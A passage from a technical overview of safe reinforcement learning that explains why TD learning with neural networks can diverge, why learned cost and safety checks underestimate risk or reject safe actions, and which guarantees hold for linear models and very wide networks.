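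*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, traces these failures to one root cause: bootstrapping methods typically do not minimise any fixed objective. Ordinary neural network training reduces a fixed measure of error. In TD learning, each step also changes the targets, so a step that reduces the current error may increase the error against the new targets.

Safe learning is hard to do without off-policy data. A learner may start from data that a safe prior policy collected, and an operator or a safety mechanism may override the learner's actions. In both cases the data come from a different policy than the one whose cost the learner is estimating.

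### How often deep networks diverge

Learning can still converge without a proof that it will. A counterexample shows only that divergence is possible, so experiments are needed to measure how often it happens in practice.

Van Hasselt and colleagues studied variants of the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play Atari video games by Q-learning with a neural network. DQN contains all three parts of the triad and still learned many games well. They tested 336 combinations of settings on 57 games, training three times for each combination and game. Rewards lay between −1 and 1 and γ was 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100, and they called any estimate beyond that *soft divergence*.

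No run diverged without limit, but soft divergence was common, occurring in 61% of the runs that used plain Q-learning. Estimates often passed a million and then fell back below 100. The values in the two-state example also shot up and then converged to zero when van Hasselt and colleagues gave its formula a second adjustable parameter.

Bootstrapping and off-policy data affected divergence roughly as expected. Soft divergence occurred in 94% of plain Q-learning runs that bootstrapped after a single step, but in 21% of those that added up ten real rewards before using an estimate. Sampling some transitions much more often than others, which makes the data more off-policy, raised the rate for plain Q-learning from 52% to 77%. Van Hasselt and colleagues had expected larger networks to behave more like tables, but with plain Q-learning the rate rose from 53% for small networks to 67% for larger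 ones.

Networks that showed soft divergence usually played poorly, though some played reasonably well with estimates around 1,000. Van Hasselt and colleagues suggest that these networks still ranked the actions in roughly the right order. A correct ranking is enough to choose the action with the highest return, but not to keep within a safety budget, because the learner has to compare the size of the predicted cost with *d*.

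More recent experiments show that the problem persists. *Rank Collapse Is Recoverable, Growing |Q| Is Not* (Bu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 612 training runs on five simulated robots. Most used soft actor-critic (SAC), a popular off-policy method in which one network chooses actions and others, called *critics*, predict the return. The critics were deliberately hard to stabilise, with two layers of 2,048 units, no normalisation and, in the main experiments, four updates per robot step. An automatic guard stopped a run when the critic's loss or predictions became enormous.

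Within 80,000 steps, the guard stopped 31 of 64 runs on a two-legged walker, 11 of 32 on a four-legged robot, and none of the 40 runs on the other three robots. The runs on each robot differed only in their random seed. Of the 33 walker runs that the guard did not stop, 30 still had growing predictions at the end, so the guard might have stopped more of them in a longer experiment.

Early growth in a run's predictions gave some warning that the guard would stop it. Bu and colleagues measured how fast the predictions had grown by step 15,000. In 78% of comparable pairs of walker runs, and 98% of pairs on the four-legged robot, the guard stopped the run with faster growth first.

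These failure rates do not describe ordinary practice. Standard-sized networks, with two layers of 256 units, kept their predictions bounded on the walker even with 16 updates per step, although those runs lasted only 40,000 steps. Both sets of experiments also measured predictions of reward. A critic that predicts cost can use the same update rule and has the same weakness in principle, but its failure rate may differ because costs are often rare.

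### What the stabilising techniques prove

DQN popularised *experience replay*, which most off-policy deep methods still use. It stores past transitions and trains the network on random samples of them, so that successive updates are less alike. Replay does not guarantee convergence in general, and it makes the data more off-policy because the stored transitions come from a mixture of old policies.

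A *target network* is a second copy of the network that computes the targets. The learner holds it fixed for *k* updates, then overwrites it with the current weights. In the experiments by van Hasselt and colleagues, methods with a target network showed the least soft divergence. But in the two-state example, a target network only slows the divergence. If the learner updates only the first state, the weight settles at the fixed target of 1.8*w*, and the next copy raises the target to 1.8 times its previous level.

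In Baird's example, waiting longer between copies does help. With γ = 0.99 and a fixed step size of 0.01, Fellows and colleagues found that the weights diverged when *k* was 1, 5 or 10 and converged when it was 500 or more. A long wait makes each round close to a complete fit. The formula in Baird's example has enough weights to match any set of targets exactly, so a complete fit behaves like a table. In the two-state example, waiting longer cannot help because the complete fit is itself unstable.

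Fellows and colleagues generalised this to nonlinear networks and off-policy data. If complete fitting is stable, learning with a target network is also stable when the fixed step size is small enough and *k* is large enough. If complete fitting is unstable, a suitable *regularisation* term, which penalises the network for moving away from its target copy, can make it stable without changing the solution.

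The theorem guarantees convergence only to a small region around a solution, and the size of that region depends on the step size. If the step size decays to zero, as in the classical proofs, target networks do not improve convergence. Someone has to tune *k*, the step size and the regularisation for each problem. The loss must also curve upwards in every direction throughout the relevant region, which is a strong condition for a large network. Finally, the theorem covers only the evaluation of one fixed policy, whereas a learning agent keeps changing its policy.

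Proofs for Q-learning, where the policy changes, are weaker. According to *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026), Q-learning can be unstable even with linear approximation, and theorists do not yet fully understand its behavior. A variant with a target network and a cap on the size of the estimates is provably stable, up to an error that depends on how well the linear formula can represent the values.

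*Normalisation* rescales the signals inside a network to keep them within a standard range. *Simplifying Deep Temporal Difference Learning* (2024) analyses mathematically why layer normalisation, combined with a penalty on large weights, stabilises TD learning. It uses both in a version of Q-learning that performs well without a target network or a large replay memory. Bu and colleagues compared critics with and without layer normalisation on the walker. The guard stopped 17 of 32 runs without it and none of 32 with it, but the normalised critics led to a lower median return.

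In other studies, the effect of normalisation depends on the method. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that normalisation made runs of PPO, an on-policy method, more consistent or improved their performance, but generally did not help SAC. *An Investigation of Batch Normalization in Off-Policy Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2025) finds that batch normalisation, which rescales signals across a batch of training examples, can cause divergence, depending on how it is used.

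*Gradient-corrected methods* address the root cause by giving TD learning a fixed objective. Baird's remedy, the residual-gradient method, minimises the squared difference between an estimate and its target, accounting for how the weights affect both. In the two-state example with only the first state updated, half the squared difference is $\tfrac12(2\gamma-1)^2w^2$. Gradient descent on this objective multiplies *w* by 1 − 0.1 × 0.64 = 0.936 each step, so the weight converges to zero on the same data that made it diverge before. The drawback, according to the survey for economists, is that this method generally converges to a different solution from ordinary TD learning.

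Later methods called GTD2 and TDC avoid this drawback for linear formulas. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) explains that they minimise the *projected Bellman error*, which counts only the part of the error that the formula can correct. They can converge with off-policy data but are uncommon in deep reinforcement learning. Fellows and colleagues report that practitioners usually find them ineffective. The methods need a second set of weights that learns faster than the first, and its learning speed is hard to tune.

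The theory for networks is also at an early stage. *Rethinking Neural Network Learning Rates* (2026) extends TDC to a two-layer network and reports finding no earlier convergence analysis for that case. *R-GTD* (2026) analyses a regularised variant with linear approximation only and leaves nonlinear functions to future work.

Some convergence proofs for ordinary TD learning cover neural networks, but under special assumptions. One applies to very wide networks whose weights barely move during training. *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD*, a theoretical study from October 2026, describes both convergence outside that setting and the mechanism that could produce it as poorly understood.

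## Why can a safety check fail even when learning converges?

A network's cost estimates can converge during training and still be wrong. The agent's safety check permits an action or a policy if its predicted cost is at most the budget *d*, so a wrong estimate can lead it to permit something unsafe (a *false pass*) or forbid something safe (a *false rejection*).

The tabular proofs limit false passes with visit counts, uniform confidence sets and exact planning. An ordinary neural network comes with none of these.

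### Estimates without visit counts

In DOPE, a low visit count raises an action's pessimistic cost. A network outputs a cost for every state and action, but the output doesn't show whether that estimate is based on a thousand visits or none.

Suppose a robot learns the costs on the cliff grid from records of a safe prior policy that stays in the top row. Every recorded cost is zero, so a network that outputs zero everywhere fits the records perfectly. Further training does not change the network, even though it predicts zero cost for stepping off the edge. The better the prior policy avoids the cliff, the fewer falls the network has to learn from.

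Bootstrapping can hide a gap in the data. Suppose the records contain a move from state A to state B but no move out of B, and that the next step from B always causes a failure with a cost of 1. With γ = 0.9, the true costs are 0.9 for A and 1 for B. Estimates of zero for both states satisfy the Bellman equation on every recorded move, and so do 1.8 for A and 2 for B. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) shows that with finite data, infinitely many wrong value functions can satisfy the equation exactly. A table has the same ambiguity, but counting the recorded moves out of each state would reveal it.

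### How small errors add up

The *Bellman error* of an estimate is the amount by which one application of the Bellman operator changes it. If this error is at most ε in every state, then

$$\max_s\big|V(s)-V^\pi(s)\big|\le\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

The bound follows from the contraction property. The estimate is within ε of its updated version, and the updated version's error is at most γ times the original error. The original error is therefore at most ε plus γ times itself, which means it is at most ε/(1 − γ). With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, it can be as large as 1.

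A robot that stays in one state and incurs an expected cost of 0.01 per step reaches this limit. With a discount factor of 0.99, its true discounted cost is 0.01/(1 − 0.99) = 1. An estimate of zero has a Bellman error of 0.01, but a check that compares this estimate with a budget of 0.1 would pass the policy even though its true cost is ten times the budget.

A smaller Bellman error does not guarantee a better estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues found that the Bellman error is only weakly related to the error in the values, because errors on the two sides of the Bellman equation can cancel. Suppose a robot moves back and forth between two states at no cost, so both true values are 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, estimates of 1 and 1 have a Bellman error of 0.01. Estimates of 0.05 and −0.05 have a Bellman error of about 0.1, although they are 20 times as accurate.

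DOPE's factor *H* allows for this accumulation, but a check that simply compares a network's output with *d* includes no such allowance.

Errors also accumulate when an agent predicts the future with a learned model, because each prediction becomes the input for the next. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, therefore concludes that a low average one-step error cannot establish safety. In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) compared two versions of a model of a four-legged robot's movements, one trained to predict a single step from real data and the other trained on its own chains of predictions. The single-step version was slightly more accurate one step ahead on short test segments, though not consistently across episodes. After 368 steps, or about seven seconds, its error was 5.9 times as large as the other version's.

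### Average, pointwise and uniform guarantees

Suppose a check has a 0.1% chance of a false pass at each step. Over 1,000 independent steps, the chance of at least one false pass is

$$1-0.999^{1000}\approx 63\%$$

Reducing this to 5% would require a chance of about 0.005% per step. A network's errors are rarely independent, because it tends to make the same mistake in similar states. False passes may therefore cluster, which makes a run with no false passes more likely but leaves the expected number at one per 1,000 steps.

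A statement that a check is "accurate" can mean three different things:

- An *average* guarantee limits the error averaged over some collection of states. The error in any particular state can be much larger.
- A *pointwise* guarantee says that, for any one state chosen in advance, the error limit holds with probability at least 1 − δ.
- A *uniform* guarantee says that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the limit holds for every state at once. A safe learner also needs it to hold at every stage of learning.

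If each of the 148 entries on the cliff grid has its own independent 95% interval, the guarantee is pointwise. On average, about seven intervals are wrong, and the chance that all are right is about 0.05%. The tabular proofs and the Gaussian-process bound that Vignola and colleagues use are uniform, meaning that they cover all points at once. Ordinary network training instead reduces an average error over the training data.

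An average can hide failures in the states that matter most for safety. Suppose a network's 95% intervals contain the true value in 96% of ordinary states but in none of the 1% of states that are dangerous. They still contain the true value in just over 95% of all states, so the network looks well calibrated. Small errors also matter more near the boundary of the safe region. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out that a small error there can cause an unsafe state to be labeled safe.

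Some recent methods offer formal guarantees that bound only the average violation rate. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) reports regions of states with a certified violation rate of at most 1%, and the chance that the certificate is wrong is at most 10⁻¹⁰. But up to 1% of the region may still lead to violations, and an agent may visit those states more often than the test sampled them.

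*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) describes a method that limits how often, on average over time, the agent takes actions that the learned safety function rates as unsafe. An unsafe action that the function wrongly rates as safe does not count towards the limit.

In small problems, researchers can compare a learned check with the exact answer. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) did this for a simulated vehicle, using 250 starting states from which an exact controller is guaranteed to keep it safe. A learned controller that received the vehicle's exact state kept it safe from 246 of them, and one that received only images kept it safe from 240.

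### Why optimisation finds the mistakes

An agent searches for actions with high reward and low predicted cost, so it can select an action whose predicted cost is low because the prediction is wrong.

Suppose ten actions all have a true cost of 0.15, and the budget is 0.1. The predictions have independent, normally distributed errors with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. Each action has a 16% chance of a false pass, but the chance that at least one of the ten passes is 82%. The lowest of the ten predictions is about 0.073 on average, less than half the true cost. In general, if the errors average zero,

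$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_a \hat Q_C(s,a)\big]\le\min_a Q_C(s,a)$$

where $Q_C$ is the true cost value and $\hat Q_C$ the prediction. Bootstrapping then copies the underestimate into the targets for earlier states.

DOPE's margins guard against this because they hold for all actions at once. Without such margins, the check's error rate on typical actions is a poor guide to its error rate on the actions the agent chooses. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) tested a hazard-prediction network on the actions the paper's trained policies took, and the network misclassified "a non-negligible fraction" of the unsafe actions as safe.

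### How often deep methods underestimate cost

Several studies have compared a policy's predicted costs with the costs it actually incurs. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, tested a Lagrangian version of soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm. At intervals during training, they ran the current policy for 100 episodes and averaged the discounted costs. On both example tasks, the network's predictions were far too low, and the policy satisfied its constraint poorly.

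Off-policy data make the errors larger but are not the only cause. In *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested two on-policy methods, CPO and a version of the Lagrangian approach that adjusts its penalty more smoothly. Compared with the true costs measured over 1,000 episodes, both methods consistently and significantly underestimated costs across several simulated tasks.

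An underestimate of cost also distorts the Lagrangian penalty. Suppose the true cost is 0.11, the prediction is 0.09 and the budget is 0.1. The multiplier λ should rise, but it falls, and the next policy is riskier. Wu and colleagues argue that this is why errors in cost do more harm than errors in reward.

Gao and colleagues' remedy, MICE, stores the unsafe states the agent has visited and adds an artificial cost near them. In their experiments, with six training runs per method, its cost predictions came close to the true costs and violations fell substantially. Adding a constant to the predicted cost worked less well. It reduced the return, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3.

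Gao and colleagues also proved that MICE's estimates converge to the correct values, but the proof assumes that the estimates are stored in a lookup table and, like the proof for Q-learning, that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. MICE also needs examples of unsafe states, which the agent normally collects by entering them. Gao and colleagues suggest using previously recorded data when collecting these examples is too expensive.

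Rare costs make underestimation harder to correct. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, trained several off-policy methods on five simulated navigation tasks, with ten runs per method. Early in training, the methods underestimated costs, and their policies exceeded the budget both while collecting data and in separate tests. Changing how the agent explored made little difference on the navigation tasks where they tried it. They concluded that underestimation, rather than the exploration rule, is the main bottleneck when costs are rare.

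### Can a network's uncertainty replace visit counts?

A common remedy is to train an ensemble and add a margin based on its disagreement. The check becomes

$$\text{mean prediction}+k\times\text{standard deviation}\le d$$

When Wu and colleagues removed the margin by setting *k* = 0, violations increased significantly, and on two tasks the method never reached a policy that met the constraint. But the margin protects the agent only if the differences between the networks' predictions are roughly as large as the networks' errors.

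Singh tested this on a published ensemble of five networks that predicts the movements of the four-legged robot. The networks' disagreement ranked the errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100 steps (1 would be perfect), but it was much too small for the size of the errors. If the errors followed a normal distribution with the stated uncertainty, 68% would be within one standard deviation. The actual figure was 16% one step ahead and 4.6% over 100 steps.

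The ensemble's design was part of the cause. The five networks shared 89% of their parameters, so errors in the shared part could not show up as disagreement between them. At each step they also received the same averaged prediction as input. When Singh fed each network its own predictions instead, coverage over 100 steps rose to 33%. Ensembles of three separately trained networks, run in the same way, reached 48% on episodes not used in training.

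Multiplying the disagreement by a single constant does not solve the problem either, because the published ensemble needed a factor of 6.6 for one-step predictions and 31 for 100-step predictions. With a separate factor for each prediction length, about the right share of errors fell within one standard deviation, but only 84% of errors in 100-step predictions fell within two, compared with the expected 95%. Very large errors, which are the most dangerous, were still more common than the model predicted.

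On unseen episodes, Singh's own retrained and rescaled models had an overall coverage of 67% over 100 steps, almost exactly on target. But coverage was close to the target in only 72 of the 180 combinations of factor, test segment and prediction length. The study covers one robot with one gait, and Singh did not train a policy, so it does not show how many safety violations these errors would cause.

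*Distribution shift*, a difference between the training data and the inputs a network later receives, can worsen calibration. Exploration causes this shift because each time the check permits a new area, the network has to evaluate states unlike those in its data.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) studied a similar problem in models that classify images of the Earth's surface. It corrected the models' confidence with a factor fitted to clear images. Under simulated cloud, this correction did not reduce one model's calibration error (the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy), which was 0.400 before and 0.403 after. Ensembles helped only partly, while adding a Gaussian process roughly halved the overconfidence under heavy cloud.

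Networks that predict robot failures show the same weakness. *SEVI* (2026) reports *balanced accuracy*, the average of a predictor's accuracy on safe attempts and its accuracy on unsafe ones. Random guessing would score 0.5. Under shifted conditions, a standard failure predictor scored 0.66 on a block-handling task and 0.58 on inserting a USB plug. SEVI's predictor, which also estimates its own uncertainty, scored higher, at 0.80 and 0.74. On the USB task, its error rate still averaged 26% across safe and unsafe attempts.

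*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) also found that accounting for uncertainty helps. A fall predictor called SafeFall classified more unsafe episodes as safe than an uncertainty-aware network did, particularly when disturbances hit the robot on uneven ground.

### When the check is too cautious

Larger margins reduce false passes but cause more false rejections. Suppose an action's true cost is 0.05 and the budget is 0.1. If an ensemble predicts a mean of 0.06 with a standard deviation of 0.03, a check that compares the mean plus two standard deviations with the budget gets 0.12 and rejects a safe action. If it rejects every available action, the agent must fall back on its safe prior policy or stop.

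False rejections can be harder to correct than false passes. An agent that takes an action because it underestimates the cost will eventually incur that cost, which provides data to correct the estimate. An agent that rejects a safe action gets no direct data about it, so its uncertainty may never shrink. SafeMDP avoids this by taking measurements at its expanders. Vignola and colleagues note that optimism about reward is not enough, because the set of permitted policies may never grow to include the best one.

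A model can also be too cautious because its data lack examples of a safe manoeuvre. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* trained a model on driving data without right turns. The resulting check classified states as unsafe if the vehicle could avoid a collision only by turning right.

A learned safe region can be somewhat smaller than the true one without doing much harm. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) found that the learned regions were smaller than the true region on a simulated course, but the vehicle still had a high safety rate and passed most of the gates.

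*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* considers a safety check that replaces an action only if the action could take the agent out of the largest region in which it can stay safe forever. The paper proves that an agent using this check never fails, and that a learning algorithm with a convergence guarantee still approaches the best safe policy. The theorem assumes that the check never passes an unsafe action or rejects a safe one.

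When a safety check is imperfect, a more cautious method is not always safer. Li and colleagues tested five methods on simulated overtaking, with 2,000 test drives each. One cautious method had 97 collisions and ran out of time on 887 drives. Their own method, which used the same type of cost predictions but a different exploration rule, had 99 collisions and no time-outs. They trained each method only once, so the small difference in collisions means little, but the cautious method was not clearly safer despite its many time-outs.

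## Which guarantees survive with linear models or very wide networks?

Safety during learning can be guaranteed without a table if a known set of features describes the problem exactly. For very wide neural networks, the available safety theorem covers only the final policy, which may exceed the budget slightly.

### Problems that known features describe

A *feature* is a number that the agent can compute from a state and an action, such as the speed at which a car would approach an obstacle. Let $\phi(s,a)$ be a list of *D* features. In a *linear Markov decision process*, the transition probabilities and rewards are weighted sums of these features:

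$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\mu(s'),\qquad r(s,a)=\phi(s,a)^\top\theta$$

The agent knows φ but not the weights μ and θ, which may differ between steps of an episode. *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2019) proves that an agent can learn efficiently in this setting, regardless of the number of states.

The assumption is easiest to picture when the features are non-negative and add up to 1. The next state can then be drawn from one of *D* fixed probability distributions, and the features give the chance of using each one. A table is also a special case, with one feature for each state-action pair that equals 1 for that pair and 0 for all others.

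Linear transitions rule out the two-state example in which learning diverged. The states in that example had features of 1 and 2, and both always led to the second state. With linear transitions, the probability of moving to the second state would be proportional to the feature, so a probability of 1 from the first state would require an impossible probability of 2 from the second. In a linear problem, the Bellman operator turns any estimate into a weighted sum of the features, so the fit can match the new values exactly. Jin and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, linear estimates stay linear for every policy only if the transitions are linear.

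The assumption is demanding, though. On the ordinary cliff grid, moves are deterministic and can lead to 38 different cells, so describing the transitions exactly takes at least 38 features. A single feature for "moving right" would not work, because where the move leads depends on the starting cell.

### From visit counts to an ellipsoid

Suppose the cost of an action is $\phi(s,a)^\top\nu$, where the weights ν are unknown. After some tries, the agent can estimate them by least squares and compute the matrix

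$$\Lambda=I+\sum_i\phi_i\phi_i^\top$$

where $\phi_i$ is the feature list of the *i*th try and *I* is the identity matrix. The confidence set contains all weights ν for which $(\nu-\hat\nu)^\top\Lambda(\nu-\hat\nu)\le\beta^2$. This set is an *ellipsoid* around the estimate $\hat\nu$, narrow in directions with a lot of data and wide in the others. If the true weights lie inside it, the predicted cost of any action is wrong by at most

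$$\beta\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi}=\frac{\beta}{\sqrt{n_\phi}}$$

Jin and colleagues interpret $n_\phi$ as the effective number of samples in the direction of $\phi$. For a table, $n_\phi$ is the visit count plus 1.

Suppose there are two features, and the agent has tried an action with features (1, 0) 99 times. The effective number of samples is 100 for that action and 1 for an action with features (0, 1). An action with features (0.99, 0.14) has an effective number of 34, even if the agent has never tried it. A table cannot use data from one action to learn about another, because its entries share no data.

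Jin and colleagues' algorithm works backwards from the last step of an episode. At each step, it fits the reward plus the estimated value of the next state to the features, adds a bonus for uncertainty, and caps the result at the highest possible return. The agent then runs an episode, always choosing the action with the highest estimate.

The algorithm computes the targets for its fit from the same data it uses for the fit, so an error limit for one fixed set of targets would not be enough. Jin and colleagues proved a limit that holds for every value function the algorithm could produce, which restores the uniform confidence that ordinary networks lack. About *D*² numbers are enough to describe any of these functions, where *D* is the number of features, so the size of the margin depends on *D* but not on the number of states.

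Over *K* episodes of *H* steps with *D* features, the regret grows no faster than $H^2\sqrt{D^3K}$, apart from constants and logarithms. This is better than the best bound for a table only when the table would need more than *D*³*H* entries, which is about 1.1 million for 38 features and 20 steps. A robot arm with 10¹⁴ cells would far exceed that if a few dozen features described it exactly.

### Safe learning with linear models

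Jin and colleagues' agent is optimistic about reward and has no safety constraint. Safe versions add a constraint in different ways.

Dongsheng Ding and colleagues adapted the Lagrangian method to linear problems with a finite number of actions. Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, report that this method's regret and total constraint violation both grow no faster than $DH^3\sqrt K$. The average violation per episode therefore tends to zero, but the bound on the total doubles whenever the number of episodes quadruples, and any particular episode can still exceed the budget.

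Amani and colleagues' own algorithm is much stricter. With high probability, it keeps the cost of every action below a threshold τ, so there are no violations. The algorithm must be given a safe action in every state and that action's cost. It splits the features of any other action into a part that points in the same direction as the safe action's features and a part at right angles to them. The cost of the first part is known, and the algorithm adds a confidence margin to its estimate for the second. It then takes the most promising action whose upper cost limit is at most τ.

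Suppose τ is 0.5, and the safe action has features (1, 0) and a cost of 0.3. If β is 20 and the agent has no other data, an action with features (1, 0.01) has an upper cost limit of 0.3 + 20 × 0.01 = 0.5, so it just passes. The agent therefore has to start with actions almost identical to the safe one, and can move further away as its margin shrinks.

This only works if such in-between actions exist. Amani and colleagues assume that the available features include the whole line from the safe action to every other action. That may be reasonable for a steering angle, but a robot that can only move up, down, left or right has no actions in between. In their example with two safe actions, the agent keeps playing the known one and never discovers that the other is better.

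A second version of their algorithm avoids this problem by choosing at random. In the example above, the agent could take an unknown action with features (0, 1) about 1% of the time and the safe action otherwise. But the threshold then applies only to the average cost over this random choice, so the unknown action itself may be dangerous, like the rare risky actions that DOPE permits.

Safety also increases the regret bound. Amani and colleagues multiply the exploration bonus by

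$$\kappa=\frac{2H}{\tau-\tau_0}+1$$

where $\tau_0$ is the cost of the safe action. The larger bonus makes up for the fact that the best safe action may not have passed the test yet. With 20 steps per episode and the costs above, κ is 201, and the main term of the regret bound is about 100 times as large as without the constraint. They describe the bound as nearly matching those of unsafe algorithms, but this is true only of how it grows with the number of episodes and features.

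In simulations with five features and 10,000 episodes, Amani and colleagues' algorithm had no violations. An unsafe algorithm that subtracted a penalty for cost had fewer violations but earned less reward when the penalty was larger. The team tuned β in its implementations, so these results do not directly test the margins in the proof.

A limit on every action can be too strict. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*, give the example of a drone that may briefly use a lot of energy but must not drain its battery. Their algorithm instead keeps the expected cost of every episode within a budget. It needs a safe policy whose expected cost is below the budget by a margin ξ, and each episode proceeds as follows:

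1. Fit optimistic estimates of reward and pessimistic estimates of safety to the features.
2. Build a policy that favours actions with a high combined score, in which a weight λ determines how much safety counts.
3. Search for the smallest λ that passes the pessimistic safety check, and run the resulting policy.
4. If even the largest allowed λ fails the check, run the known safe policy instead.

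With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy used in every episode stays within the budget. This is the same type of guarantee as DOPE's, and it still permits individual episodes with a high cost. The computing time of Kitamura and colleagues' algorithm does not depend on the number of states, whereas DOPE solves a linear program that grows with the number of states. An earlier linear method bounded the total violation but needed computing time of order $K^H$, which is 10⁶⁰ for $K$ = 1,000 episodes of $H$ = 20 steps.

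Each run of the safe policy makes the agent more certain about that policy and others close to it. Kitamura and colleagues use this to show that the agent needs the safe policy in at most about $D^3H^4/\xi^2$ episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. With ten features, 20 steps and a margin of 0.1, this bound is 16 billion episodes, but the algorithm may need far fewer. In their experiments on several linear problems, it violated no constraints and its regret grew more slowly than the number of episodes.

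The proof covers one constraint and a fixed starting state. It doesn't cover a robot with separate limits on collisions and energy use, or one that may start anywhere. Kitamura and colleagues leave both extensions to future work.

### Learning safety from what sensors show

SafeMDP uses an unvisited place's distance from measured places to estimate whether it is safe. With features, the agent can compare places by their characteristics instead. If two slopes on opposite sides of a crater look the same to a rover's sensors, measurements on one can help certify the other as safe.

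Akifumi Wachi, Yunyue Wei and Yanan Sui developed this idea in 2021 with *generalised linear models*, which pass a weighted sum of features through a fixed curve, such as one that turns the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. Their agent learns how the features it observes relate to reward and safety, and they proved that it is safe under the model's assumptions. The approach depends on the sensors distinguishing dangerous places from safe ones. More data won't help the agent tell firm sand from loose sand if both produce the same features.

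MASE, the method in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, extends this approach. It combines an ordinary learning algorithm with an *uncertainty quantifier*, which gives an upper bound on the error in each action's predicted safety cost. The agent may take an action only if the predicted cost plus this bound is below the threshold. If no action meets this condition, the agent makes an emergency stop and receives a penalty, so it learns to avoid similar situations in later episodes.

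One variant uses a generalised linear model and has proofs of both safety and near-optimal reward. The other uses a Gaussian process for the safety check and a deep network to maximise reward. The second variant's safety depends on the Gaussian process being calibrated, so the network can be wrong about reward without making the agent unsafe. But there is no proof that the network finds a near-optimal policy.

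The emergency stop has to be available and safe in every state where the agent might need it. A slow robot arm can usually brake, and a simulator can end the episode. But a car that stops in a motorway lane may cause an accident, and a drone cannot safely stop its motors in mid-air. These systems would need a sequence of actions to stop safely, such as pulling over or landing, and the agent would have to begin it while there was still time. Amani and colleagues' assumption of a known safe action in every state has the same weakness, because it excludes states from which an accident is unavoidable.

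Frequent stops can also create a lot of work. An agent that starts with little data may stop in almost every episode, and a person may have to reset the robot each time.

### Why very wide networks behave like linear models

The features in a linear model are fixed, whereas a neural network learns its own. In an extremely wide network, however, each weight needs to move only slightly during training. The network's output is then close to

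$$f(x;W)\approx f(x;W_0)+\nabla_W f(x;W_0)^\top(W-W_0)$$

where $W_0$ are the initial weights. This expression is linear in the weights, and its features are the gradients at the start of training. Theorists call this the *neural tangent kernel* regime, or lazy training.

*CRPO* (Xu, Liang and Lan, 2021) applies this idea to a network with one hidden layer of *m* units. It keeps the weights within a fixed distance *R* of their initial values. If the units share this movement equally, each unit's weights move by at most $R/\sqrt m$, which is 0.01 for *R* = 1 and 10,000 units. Each unit outputs zero unless its input is positive, and such small movements rarely switch a unit on or off. The features therefore stay close to their random initial values.

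At each update, constraint-rectified policy optimization (CRPO) estimates the current policy's reward and costs. If every estimated cost is at most its budget plus a tolerance η, it takes a step towards higher reward. Otherwise, it takes a step towards lower cost on one of the violated constraints. At the end, it picks at random one of the policies that passed the check.

Xu and colleagues proved that, with high probability, the final policy's expected cost exceeds the budget by no more than the order of

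$$\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)\sqrt T}+\frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^{2.5}\,m^{1/8}}$$

where *T* is the number of policy updates. Logarithmic factors are left out, and the cost is an average over the random choice of final policy. The same bound applies to the shortfall in return. An earlier analysis of the Lagrangian approach gave a rate of only $1/T^{1/4}$ for the excess cost, so halving it took 16 times as many updates, compared with four times for CRPO's first term.

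The second term does not shrink with more training. Halving it takes a network 256 times as wide, since 2⁸ = 256. With γ = 0.99, the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^{2.5}$ is 100,000, so at a width of 256 the term is 50,000, ignoring constants. If the cost of each step is at most 1, the discounted cost can never exceed 100, and bringing the term down to that level would take a width of 10²⁴. The theorem shows that the error vanishes as networks grow, but its bound is too loose to be useful for any network that anyone could build.

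The theorem as printed also includes a term proportional to $m/\sqrt T$ in the tolerance η, although the stated bound on excess cost has no factor of *m*. If this factor is necessary, a network 256 times as wide would need about 65,000 times as many updates to keep that term the same.

CRPO's theorem does not guarantee safety during learning. The initial policy may violate the constraints, and the agent has to run the policies that fail the check. The bound on the error of the cost estimates holds on average over the states that the current policy visits, not at every state. Xu and colleagues also assume that the data for each estimate come from the long-run behaviour of the current policy, which avoids the difficulties of off-policy learning.

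### Convergence proofs for more realistic networks

An ordinary deep network is useful largely because its features change during training. In *Understanding Deep Neural Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning via ε-Greedy Exploration*, Liu, Viano and Cevher (2022) point out that confidence ellipsoids do not apply to features that depend on the data. The matrix Λ summarises past tries using the features at one moment. If training then changes the features, two actions that had different features may now have similar ones, and the old matrix no longer measures how much evidence supports a prediction.

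According to Liu, Viano and Cevher, existing regret bounds for the lazy regime, where the features stay fixed, require a width of order *T*¹³ for *T* episodes, which is 10²⁶ for 100 episodes. They also note that lazy training cannot efficiently learn even a single unit of the kind that Xu and colleagues use, because the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

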